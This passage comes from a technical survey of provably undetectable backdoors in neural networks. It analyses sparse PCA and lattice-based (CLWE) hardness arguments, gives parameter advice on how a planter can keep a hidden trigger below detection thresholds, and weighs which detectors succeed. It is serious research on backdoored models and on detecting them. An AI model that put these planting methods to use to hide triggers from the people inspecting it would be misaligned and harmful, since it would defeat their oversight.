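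*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest possible conclusion for strings of n bits, under the extra condition that no reordering of the bits changes the planted distribution. If the low-degree advantage tends to 0 at a degree that is a large enough multiple of log n, the noisy planted strings become statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Under this condition, only the number of 1s can carry a signal, which makes the problem one-dimensional. Graphs don't satisfy the condition, because renumbering vertices moves whole rows of the adjacency matrix together.

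For Gaussian matrices, Hsieh and colleagues could rule out only tests based on the signed count of one connected pattern of fixed size. They apply this result to sparse PCA with a single symmetric Gaussian matrix. With n = 1,000,000, their example has a direction with about 250 nonzero coordinates and a signal strength of about 63. Up to logarithmic factors, exhaustive search needs a strength of about 16 and the known fast algorithms need about 250. The theorem shows that no signed count of triangles, or of any other fixed connected pattern, detects this signal as n grows, but it does not cover spectral methods.

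In November, Chen and Li (2026) filled much of that gap with *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests*. If the clean matrix is symmetric with independent Gaussian entries, and the low-degree advantage tends to 0 at a degree that is a large enough multiple of log n, then no test that uses only the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix can work, no matter how long it runs. The theorem does not require symmetry in the planted distribution, and it covers the single-matrix version of sparse PCA. It does not cover methods that change the entries before computing eigenvalues, such as covariance thresholding.

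Eigenvectors are not covered either, and Chen and Li prove that they cannot be covered. They hide Mao's code in a matrix's eigenvectors without changing the distribution of its eigenvalues. A polynomial-time test that reads the eigenvectors then detects the hidden code after a small amount of noise is added.

The same two researchers studied graphs in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026). They start with a sparse random graph in which each vertex has c neighbours on average, and add a fixed graph at a random place. If the low-degree advantage tends to 0 at degree D and the added graph's treewidth grows more slowly than D/log n, then no test, however slow, detects the noisy version. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and is 1 for a tree and k − 1 for a clique of k vertices. When c is at most 1, the treewidth condition is unnecessary,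 but D must grow faster than log n. For large c, some condition on the added graph is necessary, because Chen and Li construct graphs that remain statistically detectable after noise even though the low-degree advantage tends to 0 at degree (log n)².

A theorem that rules out every test, fast or slow, cannot confirm a statistical-computational gap, because exhaustive search succeeds in such a gap by definition. In the hard range for sparse PCA, the 2026 theorems can exclude only particular kinds of test, such as those based on eigenvalues or on counts of a fixed pattern.

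### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence that a trigger is hard to detect | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that clean and planted distributions are statistically close | No test works, fast or slow | The real clean distribution may differ from the one in the proof |
| Reduction from a well-studied problem | A fast test would also solve that problem | The starting problem may turn out to be easy, or the reduction may not cover the sizes in question |
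| Low-degree bound in a problem like the successful ones | Low-degree polynomials fail, and other fast algorithms probably do too | A fast algorithm may exploit structure that polynomials miss |
| Low-degree bound in an unfamiliar or algebraic problem | Low-degree polynomials fail | Known fast algorithms have beaten such bounds |
| Failed attempts to find a fast test | Known methods do not work | Few people may have tried, and AI systems have recently solved long-open problems |

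Lower bounds for sum-of-squares programs or statistical queries belong in the same category as low-degree bounds. Wein calls hardness shown by reduction from planted clique "perhaps the 'gold standard'" because it avoids the question of which problems the low-degree method suits. However, reductions are less precise and have not reproduced some of the sharp thresholds that low-degree calculations predict. Reductions and low-degree calculations also support each other, since a low-degree calculation can suggest which hardness result a reduction should try to prove and can provide evidence for the assumption the reduction starts from.

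### A checklist for one prediction

Four questions cover most of the known failures:

1. Does the problem contain noise? If a small random change to every entry would destroy the signal, exact algebra may find it.
2. Is the hidden structure algebraic? Warning signs are planted data computed from a short secret by equations, polynomials or a code.
3. Is the clean distribution a product? If clean entries depend on each other, a fast test may use eigenvalues or crowded regions that low-degree polynomials miss.
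4. Is there also a reduction, and does it cover the distributions and sizes in question?

Sparse PCA does well on all four. Replacing each weight x by √0.9·x + √0.1·g, where g is fresh Gaussian noise, reduces a spike strength of 0.3 to 0.27 and changes nothing else about the problem. The secret direction has random positions and signs, with no equations connecting them. Clean weights are independent Gaussians, at least before training. Reductions from planted clique cover much of the hard range as the layer grows. The counterexamples therefore give little reason to doubt the predicted threshold for sparse PCA in very large layers.

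A planter who is free to choose an algebraic structure, however, can create a planting that low-degree tests miss but another fast test finds. Mao's construction also works for Gaussian data. The planter draws a symmetric matrix of Gaussian numbers, keeps their absolute values and sets their signs according to the code. Each entry still has exactly a standard Gaussian distribution, any small set of entries is independent, and the low-degree advantage is exactly 0. The planter could publish a correct proof of these properties, but a detector that knows the method, as the definition of undetectability assumes, would keep only the signs, run the rank test and find the planting in linear time. Slightly perturbing the entries afterwards would not prevent detection.

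An algebraic secret can still be hard to find. Much of modern cryptography relies on noisy linear equations modulo a large number, which are as algebraic as Mao's code. The evidence that these equations are hard to solve comes from reductions from lattice problems and from long study of attacks designed for them. A planter with an algebraic secret needs evidence of that kind, because a low-degree calculation would also predict hardness for a code that a detector can break.

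## From sparse PCA to a one-layer ReLU network

Sparse PCA concerns a list of random vectors, whereas a detector receives a network. Goldwasser and colleagues connected the two by choosing a network so simple that its weights are a list of random vectors. They present it in an appendix with a proof sketch, and say they did not try to optimise it.

### The network and its trigger

An input x is a list of d numbers, scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and neuron i has a vector gᵢ of d incoming weights. Honest training draws all these weights from the standard Gaussian distribution and never changes them. Each neuron computes the weighted sum gᵢ·x and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The network then averages the m results and compares the average with a threshold τ:

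h(x) = sign( (1/m) Σ ReLU(gᵢ·x) − τ )

The threshold τ is the only number that training fits to the data.

The planter follows the same procedure but draws each gᵢ from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret unit vector with k nonzero coordinates. To activate the trigger, she adds λv to an input, for some length λ. The weighted sum of neuron i becomes

gᵢ·x + λ(gᵢ·v)

The first term has variance close to 1 across the neurons, and the second has variance λ²(1 + θ). The extra variance from the second term raises the average ReLU output, because the ReLU of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If the average rises above τ, the answer changes from −1 to +1. The trigger cannot change the answer from +1 to −1, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this a one-way backdoor.

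### Why detecting the trigger is the sparse PCA test

Anyone with a program that tells planted networks from clean ones can use it to test any list of m vectors for a sparse spike. They install the vectors as the neurons' incoming weights, set τ from the training data by the honest procedure, and run the program on the resulting network. This network has exactly the distribution that honest training produces if the vectors are clean, and exactly the planter's distribution if they contain a spike. The test therefore has the same advantage on vectors as the program has on networks.

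This reduction introduces no error, unlike the reductions from planted clique to sparse PCA, which introduce small ones. It also works in reverse, since one can run a sparse PCA test on the first layer and ignore τ. Neither the training data nor τ helps the detector, because the planter does not change the data and anyone can compute τ from the weights and the data.

Therefore, if sparse PCA is hard for the planter's choice of d, m, k and θ, every efficient method of inspecting the weights fails, including methods not yet invented. Goldwasser and colleagues single out spectral methods. The simplest of these, which checks the top eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix, fails even without a hardness assumption. When m equals d, Ding and colleagues' formulas put that eigenvalue at about 4, whether or not the weights contain a spike of strength below 1.

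### Checking the parameters

Goldwasser and colleagues state that spiked and clean weights are indistinguishable when m is proportional to d, k is d^α for some α up to 1/2, and θ is O(1), meaning it stays below some constant as d grows. They attribute this result to Brennan and Bresler, but a constant θ is too large for it to hold when k is well below √d.

Suppose d = m = 1,000,000, k = 63 (about d^0.3) and θ = 0.5, which meet the stated conditions. The spike raises the variance of each hidden coordinate by θ/k, or 0.0079. The variance of a clean coordinate, measured over a million neurons, has a standard error of √(2/m), or 0.0014. The measured variances of the hidden coordinates are therefore about 5.6 standard errors above the clean value on average, and about half of the 63 exceed that level. Only about one clean network in a hundred has any coordinate that high. A detector that flags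 coordinates whose variance is more than 5.6 standard errors above the clean value almost never misses the spike, and it needs only one pass over the weights.

This detector flags only about half of the hidden coordinates, but the rest can be found from their covariances with the flagged ones. The covariance of any two hidden coordinates is about eight standard errors from 0, and its sign shows whether their entries in v have the same sign.

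A larger network makes this test stronger. With m = d, the hidden coordinates stand out by

θ · d^(1/2−α) / √2

standard errors, while the largest of d clean fluctuations grows only like √(2 log d). For every fixed θ above 0 and every α below 1/2, the test therefore succeeds once d is large enough. The formal claim about the backdoor assumes that α is strictly below 1/2, so it falls entirely in this range if θ is constant.

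Brennan and Bresler actually proved hardness only for θ well below

k / √(m log m)

which is about 0.017 in this example. Without the logarithm, the limit is k/√m, or 0.063, the approximate threshold of covariance thresholding. Choudhary and colleagues later stated the assumption with a θ that shrinks as the network grows. They require it to be of smaller order than k√(log d/m), which is 0.23 here. The three limits differ only by logarithmic factors, but at this size the smallest and largest differ by a factor of almost 14.

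A spike near the top of that range is unsafe. At θ = 0.3, the covariance of each hidden pair is 4.8 standard errors from 0. A hidden coordinate has about 31 hidden partners with covariances at least that large, while a clean coordinate has about two such partners among the million coordinates. A planter using this layer should therefore keep θ below about 0.06, and below 0.017 to rely on the proof.

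She could instead spread the secret over k = √d = 1,000 coordinates. At θ = 0.5, each hidden variance then rises by only about a third of a standard error, and the standard fast tests no longer find the spike reliably. But a test that adds up all the squared weights still has an advantage of about 0.28θ when m = d, or 0.14 here. With a constant θ, the construction therefore fails even the o(1) definition of undetectability, and if θ shrinks, the advantage falls only in proportion. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the construction's guarantee as o(1) rather than negligible, which is weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues' own definition requires.

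### What a weaker spike does to the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the trigger works when its length λ exceeds 1/θ. Since θ is at most 1, the planter has to add a vector longer than the input. The required length is 2 at θ = 0.5. In the example with k = 63, it is about 16 at θ = 0.063 and 59 at θ = 0.017, so the change is not slight even though it affects only 63 coordinates. With m = d, the required length grows at least as fast as d^(1/2−α).

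However, their condition is much stricter than necessary. The proof uses λθ as a lower bound on the spread of the weighted sums, but the actual spread is

σ = √(1 + λ²(1 + θ))

The highest threshold they consider is τ = 1, and the average exceeds it once σ passes 2.51. This takes a trigger of length 1.88 at θ = 0.5, 2.23 at θ = 0.06, and 2.30 at θ = 0, where the network is clean. A weaker spike therefore barely lengthens the trigger, because most of the effect comes from adding a long vector and would occur without any planting.

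Using the trigger also reveals the secret direction v to anyone who sees a single triggered input. A trigger of length 4 changes each of the 63 hidden coordinates by about 0.5, while a typical coordinate of a unit input with a million coordinates is about 0.001. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows v can activate the trigger on any other input. Knowing v also makes it possible to confirm the planting, because at θ = 0.06 the mean square of the weights along v is about 42 standard errors above the value expected without planting.

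### What the secret is worth

The mean activation, which is the average the network compares with τ, is about 0.40 for a unit input alone. Someone without the secret can raise it to about 1.64 in a clean network by adding any perpendicular vector of length 4 whose direction does not depend on the weights. Adding the secret vector of the same length to a planted network with θ = 0.3 raises it to about 1.86, so the spike accounts for only 0.22 of the total increase of 1.46. At any trigger length, the secret multiplies the mean activation by at most √(1 + θ), which is 1.14 at θ = 0.3 and 1.03 at θ = 0.06.

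Someone who can read the weights can choose a better direction than a random one. One option is the top eigenvector of the weights' covariance matrix, along which the variance is much higher than along the secret direction. Averaging all the neurons' incoming weights into a single vector works even better, because this average direction raises the mean of the neurons' weighted sums, while the secret direction only widens their spread.

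The table gives the mean activation in two networks after adding a vector of length 4. The first network has the layer from the section on sparse PCA, with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 neurons, k = 40 and θ = 0.3. The second has a million inputs and a million neurons, with k = 63 and θ = 0.06.

| Added vector | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random direction | 1.64 | 1.64 |
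| Secret direction | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| The k coordinates with the largest average weights | 1.95 | 1.71 |
| Top eigenvector | 2.43 | 3.22 |
| Average of all weight vectors | 2.83 | 4.36 |

The last two vectors change every coordinate of the input, while the secret changes only k, so comparing them with the secret is not entirely fair if the number of changed coordinates matters. The vector in the fourth row also changes only k coordinates. These are the ones whose weights, averaged over all neurons, are furthest from 0, and the vector changes each in the direction of its average weight. This public vector has the same length as the secret one, yet it raises the activation slightly more in both networks.

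The secret can do better than this sparse public vector when k is close to √d. With a million inputs and a million neurons, k = 1,000 and θ = 0.5, the secret gives about 1.99 and the public vector about 1.88. The average of all weight vectors gives 4.36, more than either, so the secret is useful only to a planter who must leave most coordinates unchanged.

Proving that a trigger is hard to detect therefore does not show that it gives its owner much advantage. Both networks in the table have a backdoor strength below 1, as Bogdanov and colleagues define it. They also object more generally that the 2022 paper does not analyse whether an attacker without the key could do as well as the planter. The reduction to sparse PCA cannot settle this, because it concerns only whether the two kinds of weights can be told apart.

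An attacker does not need to read this network's weights to change its output. The average ReLU of a clean layer depends almost entirely on the input's length. For unit inputs and a million neurons, it is 0.399 and typically varies by only about 0.0006 between inputs, so a threshold that gives some inputs +1 and others −1 must lie within a few thousandths of 0.399. Adding a random vector of length 0.1 raises the average by about 0.002, which is enough to change most −1 outputs to +1.

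This also means the network can hardly learn anything from unit inputs, because its answers depend on small random differences between the drawn weights, which are unrelated to the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their argument also works if the average gives some neurons more weight than others, but such an average still depends mainly on the input's length. Eggen and colleagues similarly object that fitting a single threshold severely limits what the network can learn, and add that the construction has not been shown to be useful in practice.

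A natural repair is to give half of the neurons a negative sign in the final sum, so that the output no longer simply measures the input's length. This also disables the trigger, because a wider spread along v then raises the positive and negative contributions equally. Such networks are easy to fool even without a secret. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a random network's output weights have random signs, an attacker can usually flip the answer by moving the input a short distance along the gradient. The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest, and anyone can compute it from the weights. The distance is about 1/√d of the input's length, or a thousandth for an input with a million coordinates.

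## Lattice problems and networks with cosine features

Planting a trigger in the ReLU network raises the variance of the weights along a secret direction, so adding up the squared weights always gives some evidence of the trigger. The main white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this by leaving the variance almost unchanged and giving the weights a periodic pattern along the secret direction. The evidence that this pattern is hard to detect comes from lattice problems.

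### A hidden periodic pattern

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced the detection problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) in *Continuous LWE*. In the version used here, a detector receives a list of vectors and must decide whether they come from a null or a planted distribution. In the null distribution, the vectors are standard Gaussian. In the planted distribution, there is a secret unit vector u, and the projection of each vector onto u lies close to one of a series of values spaced 1/γ apart. Values near 0 are more common, following a bell curve. In all directions perpendicular to u, the planted vectors are exactly Gaussian. They therefore form thin parallel layers, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are about β/γ thick, where β is a noise parameter.

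Someone who knows u can multiply each vector's projection onto u by γ and take the fractional part. If the layers are so thin that this fractional part is always within 0.01 of the same value, a clean vector falls in that range only 2% of the time, so ten vectors are enough to tell layered vectors from clean ones.

Bruna and colleagues prove that, for a given u, the distributions of a single planted vector and a single clean one have a total variation distance of more than 1/2 when β is below 1/32 and γ is at least 1. A detector with unlimited time could find the pattern by trying a fine grid of directions, so only computational difficulty can hide it.

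### Why averages reveal almost nothing

When the layers are thin, the variance along u differs from 1 by about

2(2πγ)² · e^(−2π²γ²)

The difference is so small because the variance is the average of a smooth function, and a sum over closely spaced points approximates the integral of a bell curve extremely well. The table shows how quickly the evidence disappears as the layers get closer together.

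| γ | Change in variance along u | Vectors needed to notice it if u is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | about 100 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^−7 | about 5 × 10^13 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^−32 | about 10^64 |

Higher moments do little better until the degree is very high. Take a polynomial of degree r in the projection, scaled to have variance 1 on clean vectors and chosen to be uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. For even r, planting shifts its average by about

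2(2πγ)^r · e^(−2π²γ²) / √(r!)

For γ = 2, the shift is about 6 × 10^−22 at degree 20. It peaks near degree (2πγ)² ≈ 158, where it is about 0.36. A detector that doesn't know u can only do worse.

Bruna and colleagues also prove a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which can query the average of any function of the data. If γ grows at least as fast as √n, where n is the number of coordinates, these algorithms need exponentially many queries, even if each answer is exponentially precise.

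A small γ is unsafe, however, because the pattern can be detected by computing the covariance matrix of about e^(cγ²) vectors, for some constant c. If γ is smaller than √n by a factor of some power of n, this simple test takes less than exponential time. The hardness theorem therefore requires γ to be at least proportional to √n.

### Why the layers need some thickness

If the layers have no thickness, lattice-basis reduction finds the secret in polynomial time, as it does in the clustering problem with exact projections. The attack is easiest to describe for the original version of CLWE, in which each Gaussian vector y comes with a number

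z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1)

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. In the null distribution, z is uniform between 0 and 1. Keeping only the vectors whose z is close to a chosen value produces the layers.

With n + 1 vectors, the algorithm finds integer coefficients, not all zero, that make the combination of the vectors almost zero. Applying the same coefficients to the z values gives γ times the projection of this tiny vector onto u. Since that product is much smaller than 1, reducing it modulo 1 loses no information, and the result is an ordinary linear equation for u. Solving n such equations for u is routine.

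The coefficients are very large, and they also multiply the noise. Unless β is exponentially small, the combined noise wraps around the interval from 0 to 1 many times, so the equation carries no information. With many more vectors, combinations with small coefficients exist, but finding them is a hard lattice problem. A planter can therefore use layers as thin as any fixed power of 1/n, which is thin enough for a reliable trigger.

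### From worst-case lattices to random vectors

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors in n-dimensional space. GapSVP, a standard lattice problem, is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than that length times some factor. For factors that are a fixed power of n, no known algorithm solves this for every lattice in polynomial time, even on a quantum computer.

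Bruna and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for CLWE would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice. They require γ to be at least 2√n and γ/β to be at most polynomial in n. Their Gaussian vectors have variance 1/(2π), so for vectors with variance 1 the first requirement becomes γ ≥ 0.8√n.

The central step turns a lattice problem into CLWE data. Every lattice L has a dual lattice, made up of the points whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Suppose t is a dual lattice point plus a small unknown offset w, and we want to find w from t. For any point y of L, the inner product y·t equals a whole number plus y·w, so we can compute y·w modulo 1 without knowing w. With random points y from L and a little added noise, these values have the form of CLWE data with a secret proportional to w, so a CLWE solver can find w. A quantum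 procedure uses this to produce shorter random points of L, and repeating the process eventually gives short vectors.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a simpler reduction to CLWE from ordinary learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo a whole number q. The reduction divides each equation by q and adds noise to the coefficients so that they are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It then adds a random whole number to each coefficient to make it look Gaussian. Because the secret consists of whole numbers, this changes the equation only by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1. Rescaling the result gives CLWE.

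This reduction runs on an ordinary computer. Combined with earlier work on LWE, it shows that CLWE is hard if GapSVP is hard for ordinary computers, although the GapSVP lattices have only about √n dimensions. The reduction also covers secrets with few nonzero coordinates, and Gupte and colleagues point out that this allows smaller undetectable triggers. If solving LWE takes nearly exponential time, CLWE is hard even when γ is only slightly larger than √(log n).

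### The theorem for random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are a method for learning nonlinear functions that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons with random incoming weights, and each neuron computes a cosine:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training draws each gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then fits the output weights wᵢ to the data. People use this method in practice, unlike the ReLU network with its single trained threshold.

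The planter chooses a secret vector v that is nonzero in k of the d input coordinates and has length 2√k. She draws the gᵢ from a layered distribution in which gᵢ·v is always very close to a whole number plus one half. The weights on the other d − k coordinates are ordinary Gaussian numbers. To activate the trigger, she adds v to an input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of the cosine and therefore of the weighted sum and the answer. This trigger can change −1 to +1 or +1 to −1, whereas the ReLU trigger can only change −1 to +1.

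Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the planter can set k to d^(1/c) for any constant c. If GapSVP or a related problem about finding short vectors is hard for quantum computers, every polynomial-time white-box detector has a negligible advantage. The proof uses the same kind of reduction as the proof for the ReLU network, with CLWE in place of sparse PCA.

The planter tampers only with the random numbers. She uses the client's data and follows the prescribed procedure. The client can fit the output weights by any efficient method, including one designed for robustness. Even a cryptographic proof that she ran the right program on the right data would not expose the trigger unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

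The trigger is guaranteed to work only if the weighted sum on the original input is not too close to 0, because gᵢ·v is only approximately a half-integer and the small errors add up over m neurons. If some inputs violate this condition, the theorem still applies to the others.

### What the key adds

The theorem does not compare the planter with an attacker who has no key. In a clean network, the correlation between a cosine feature at x and at x + v is e^(−2π²γ²), where γ is the length of v. When γ = 1, this is about 3 × 10^−9. Changing one input coordinate by 1, which requires no key, therefore leaves the features almost uncorrelated with their previous values and should flip about half of all answers.

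An attacker who can run the network could try a few such changes and would need about two attempts on average. Each change would be shorter than the planter's trigger and affect fewer coordinates. With her key, the planter needs neither these attempts nor access to the network, because one fixed vector works on almost every input.

This follows from how the trigger is hidden. The factor e^(−2π²γ²) also appears in the formula for the change in variance, so a trigger short enough to leave a clean network's features correlated would noticeably change the variance of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their trigger is far shorter than natural adversarial changes, whose length they estimate at about √d. But that estimate is for classifiers in general, and a network with these cosine features is much more sensitive.

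### An implementation

In September 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reported a working version of the backdoor in ordinary numerical software. The main test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 neurons, and its secret key was a vector spread over 10 coordinates. Its accuracy on normal inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. Adding the secret key to the inputs flipped 87% of the answers, and adding a random fake key flipped 49%, as the correlation argument predicts. When the researchers made the projections cluster more tightly around half-integers, the secret key flipped at least 99.8% of the answers.

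They compared planted and clean networks with six statistical tests. Three checked whether individual weights followed a Gaussian distribution and whether the weights' covariance matrix had unusually large eigenvalues. The others compared the networks' output values, their rates of positive answers and the shape of their confidence scores. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. They repeated two of the tests across ten configurations, with up to 128 inputs and secrets of up to 40 coordinates, and again found no significant difference.

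These results confirm that the trigger works, but they provide little evidence that it is hard to detect. With k = 10, γ is about 6.3 and planting changes the variance by less than 10^−339, so no eigenvalue test could have succeeded. The researchers did not report trying lattice-basis reduction, which may well succeed at such small sizes. They state that they chose their dimensions for convenience and that these should not be read as cryptographically meaningful.

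The reductions give little protection for larger layers either. For a secret with k nonzero coordinates among d, the reduction of Gupte and colleagues starts from LWE with ℓ unknowns, where ℓ·log₂ q must be well below k·log₂(d/k). With d = 4,096, k = 64 and q = 4,096, ℓ must be well below 32, and LWE with so few unknowns is easy to solve. A secret spread over all 4,096 coordinates allows up to about 340 unknowns, still fewer than the 512 in the smallest version of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard based on a related problem. The proof does not show that detection is harder than solving LWE at these sizes, though it could be.

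### Comparison with planted clique

Researchers have studied planted clique since the early 1990s. CLWE dates only from 2020, but LWE dates from 2005, and in 1997 Miklós Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork based an encryption scheme on a similar hidden direction. Lattice problems have also attracted more determined attacks, because breaking them would compromise widely used software. Most web servers and browsers support the lattice-based scheme ML-KEM, as Ryan notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026).

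Unlike the hardness of CLWE, the hardness of planted clique has not been derived from a worst-case problem, so someone could refute the planted clique conjecture without solving any other famous problem. A fast algorithm for typical CLWE instances would solve lattice problems on every lattice, even the hardest ones.

The lattice assumption also gives a stronger guarantee than planted clique does. For planted clique, counting edges has an advantage of a fixed power of 1/n, and exhaustive search takes only quasi-polynomial time. For CLWE with γ = 2√k, the variance changes by roughly e^(−79k), which is negligible when k is a power of d. The best known attacks on general lattices take exponential time. Pooling weak evidence across thousands of networks therefore doesn't help a repository screen them, provided the networks are large enough for the theorem to apply.

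### Lattice attacks in 2026

AI systems found new attacks on lattice cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic said it does not extend to lattice cryptography generally (The Hacker News, 2026).

On November 30, Anthropic published a more far-reaching result, a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. The vectors in these lattices follow an algebraic pattern, which cryptographers use to make their schemes more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as n^(O(log n)) when the number of structured components is fixed, in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). This growth is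 quasi-polynomial, whereas experts had expected it to be exponential.

The attack is not practical. CIRG estimates it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest standard parameters. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Its lattice standards use structured lattices, so that statement is not direct evidence about the general lattices behind the backdoor theorem.

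CIRG's assessment does address general lattices. Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and no improved classical attack on mainstream systems that use structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured systems, and CIRG regards the findings as "meaningful evidence" for their security. CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time, but these too concern structured lattices.

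The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues is therefore unaffected. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem on all lattices, and an algorithm for one special family does not contradict that. The planter does not need structured lattices, because honest training draws unstructured Gaussian weights. A quasi-polynomial attack on general lattices would not refute the assumption either, but a planter would then need much larger networks for the same protection.

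If someone found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for general lattices, the reduction by Bruna and colleagues would no longer be evidence that CLWE is hard. The reduction by Gupte and colleagues would still apply to detectors running on ordinary computers, as long as lattice problems remained hard for those computers.

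## Deep networks where planting leaves almost no trace

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a class of deep networks, a planter can draw weights from almost the same distribution as clean ones, so even a detector with unlimited time gains very little by reading the weights. In the network with cosine features, by contrast, planted weights differ greatly from clean ones, and only the difficulty of lattice problems prevents a detector from noticing. In the deep networks, the planter relies on that difficulty only to stop other people from finding a trigger as good as hers.

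### The networks the theorem covers

The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes them.
- The later layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. If two vectors enter these layers a distance r apart, the outputs are between αr and βr apart, for some positive α and β. Training can otherwise set these layers freely.
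- The inputs are lists of whole numbers between −B and B, where B is at most a fixed power of n.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard way to compress data. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such matrices roughly preserve the distances between points, as long as the points do not depend on the matrix and there are not too many of them.

An attacker who knows the matrix can choose points that violate this. Because n is larger than m, Gaussian elimination quickly finds a nonzero vector x with Ax = 0, and adding x to any input leaves the output unchanged. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the third condition is needed to stop this attack. The attacker could scale x down if inputs only had to be small, or scale it up and round it if they only had to be whole numbers. The problem becomes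 hard only when inputs must be both small and whole.

In the second condition, the upper limit β ensures that two inputs that nearly coincide after the first layer also have nearly equal outputs. The lower limit α ensures that the later layers do not map other inputs close together in a way that anyone could exploit.

### How the planter makes the first layer

The secret is a sign vector z, a list of n random entries, each +1 or −1. For each row, the planter draws a clean row a and a tiny random number b, and then shifts the row along z:

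a′ = a + ((b − a·z)/n) · z

The new row satisfies a′·z = b. Once she has done this for every row, Az is almost zero. She trains the later layers in the normal way. To activate the trigger, she adds z to an input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they do for x alone, and the output barely changes.

Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 100. In a clean row, a·z is typically about 100 in size, so the shift changes each weight by about 0.01. With these changes, the planter can bring all 100 sums below 2 × 10^−28.

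### Why the planted matrix is almost Gaussian

A clean matrix has many sign vectors that it nearly sends to zero. For a given sign vector, the chance that one clean row's signed sum is within 2 × 10^−28 of zero is about 2^−99, so the chance that all 100 rows meet this bound is about 2^−9900. There are 2^10,000 sign vectors, so a clean matrix has on average about 2^100, or 10^30, vectors as good as the planter's. The planter chooses her vector first and then a matrix to match it, because finding such a vector for an existing matrix is too hard.

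Choosing them in this order slightly changes the distribution of the matrix. A matrix with more of these vectors can arise in more ways, so planting produces it more often. If N(A) is the number of such vectors for a matrix A, the likelihood ratio is N(A) divided by its average over clean matrices. The ratio for planted clique has the same form, with cliques in place of sign vectors. If N were the same for every matrix, the planted and clean distributions would be identical. The proof therefore has to show that N varies little, meaning E[N²]/E[N]² is close to 1.

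E[N²] depends on how often a matrix nearly sends two given sign vectors to zero. Let ρ be the number of positions where the two vectors agree minus the number where they differ, divided by n. If a row has a tiny sum for one of them, its chance of having a tiny sum for the other rises by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²). The rows are independent, so

E[N²]/E[N]² ≈ average of (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2)

over random pairs of sign vectors. In a typical pair, ρ is about 1/√n in size, or 0.01 in the example. The factor is then 1.00005 for one row and 1.005 for all 100. Nearly identical vectors have a much larger factor, but such pairs are so rare that they add almost nothing. The ratio is therefore about 1 + m/(2n).

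Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance by a constant times √((m/n) · log(n/m)), plus a term that shrinks exponentially in m. Without the constant and the logarithm, this bound is 0.1 in the example. The ratio of 1.005 gives a tighter limit, because no test's advantage can exceed ½√(1.005 − 1), which is about 0.035.

A test that adds up the squared weights comes close to this limit. In the example, planting lowers the expected sum from 1,000,000 to 999,900, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 1,414. The test's advantage is therefore about 0.028, and no other test, however slow, can do much better on a single network. But pooling about 1,300 networks, each with its own secret, would raise the advantage to 0.8.

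Cryptographers have long planted secrets in algebraic functions, where symmetry keeps the number of solutions constant or nearly constant. Real-valued weighted sums lack this symmetry because similar inputs have similar sums, so the advantage here is not negligible.

### Finding such a vector without the secret

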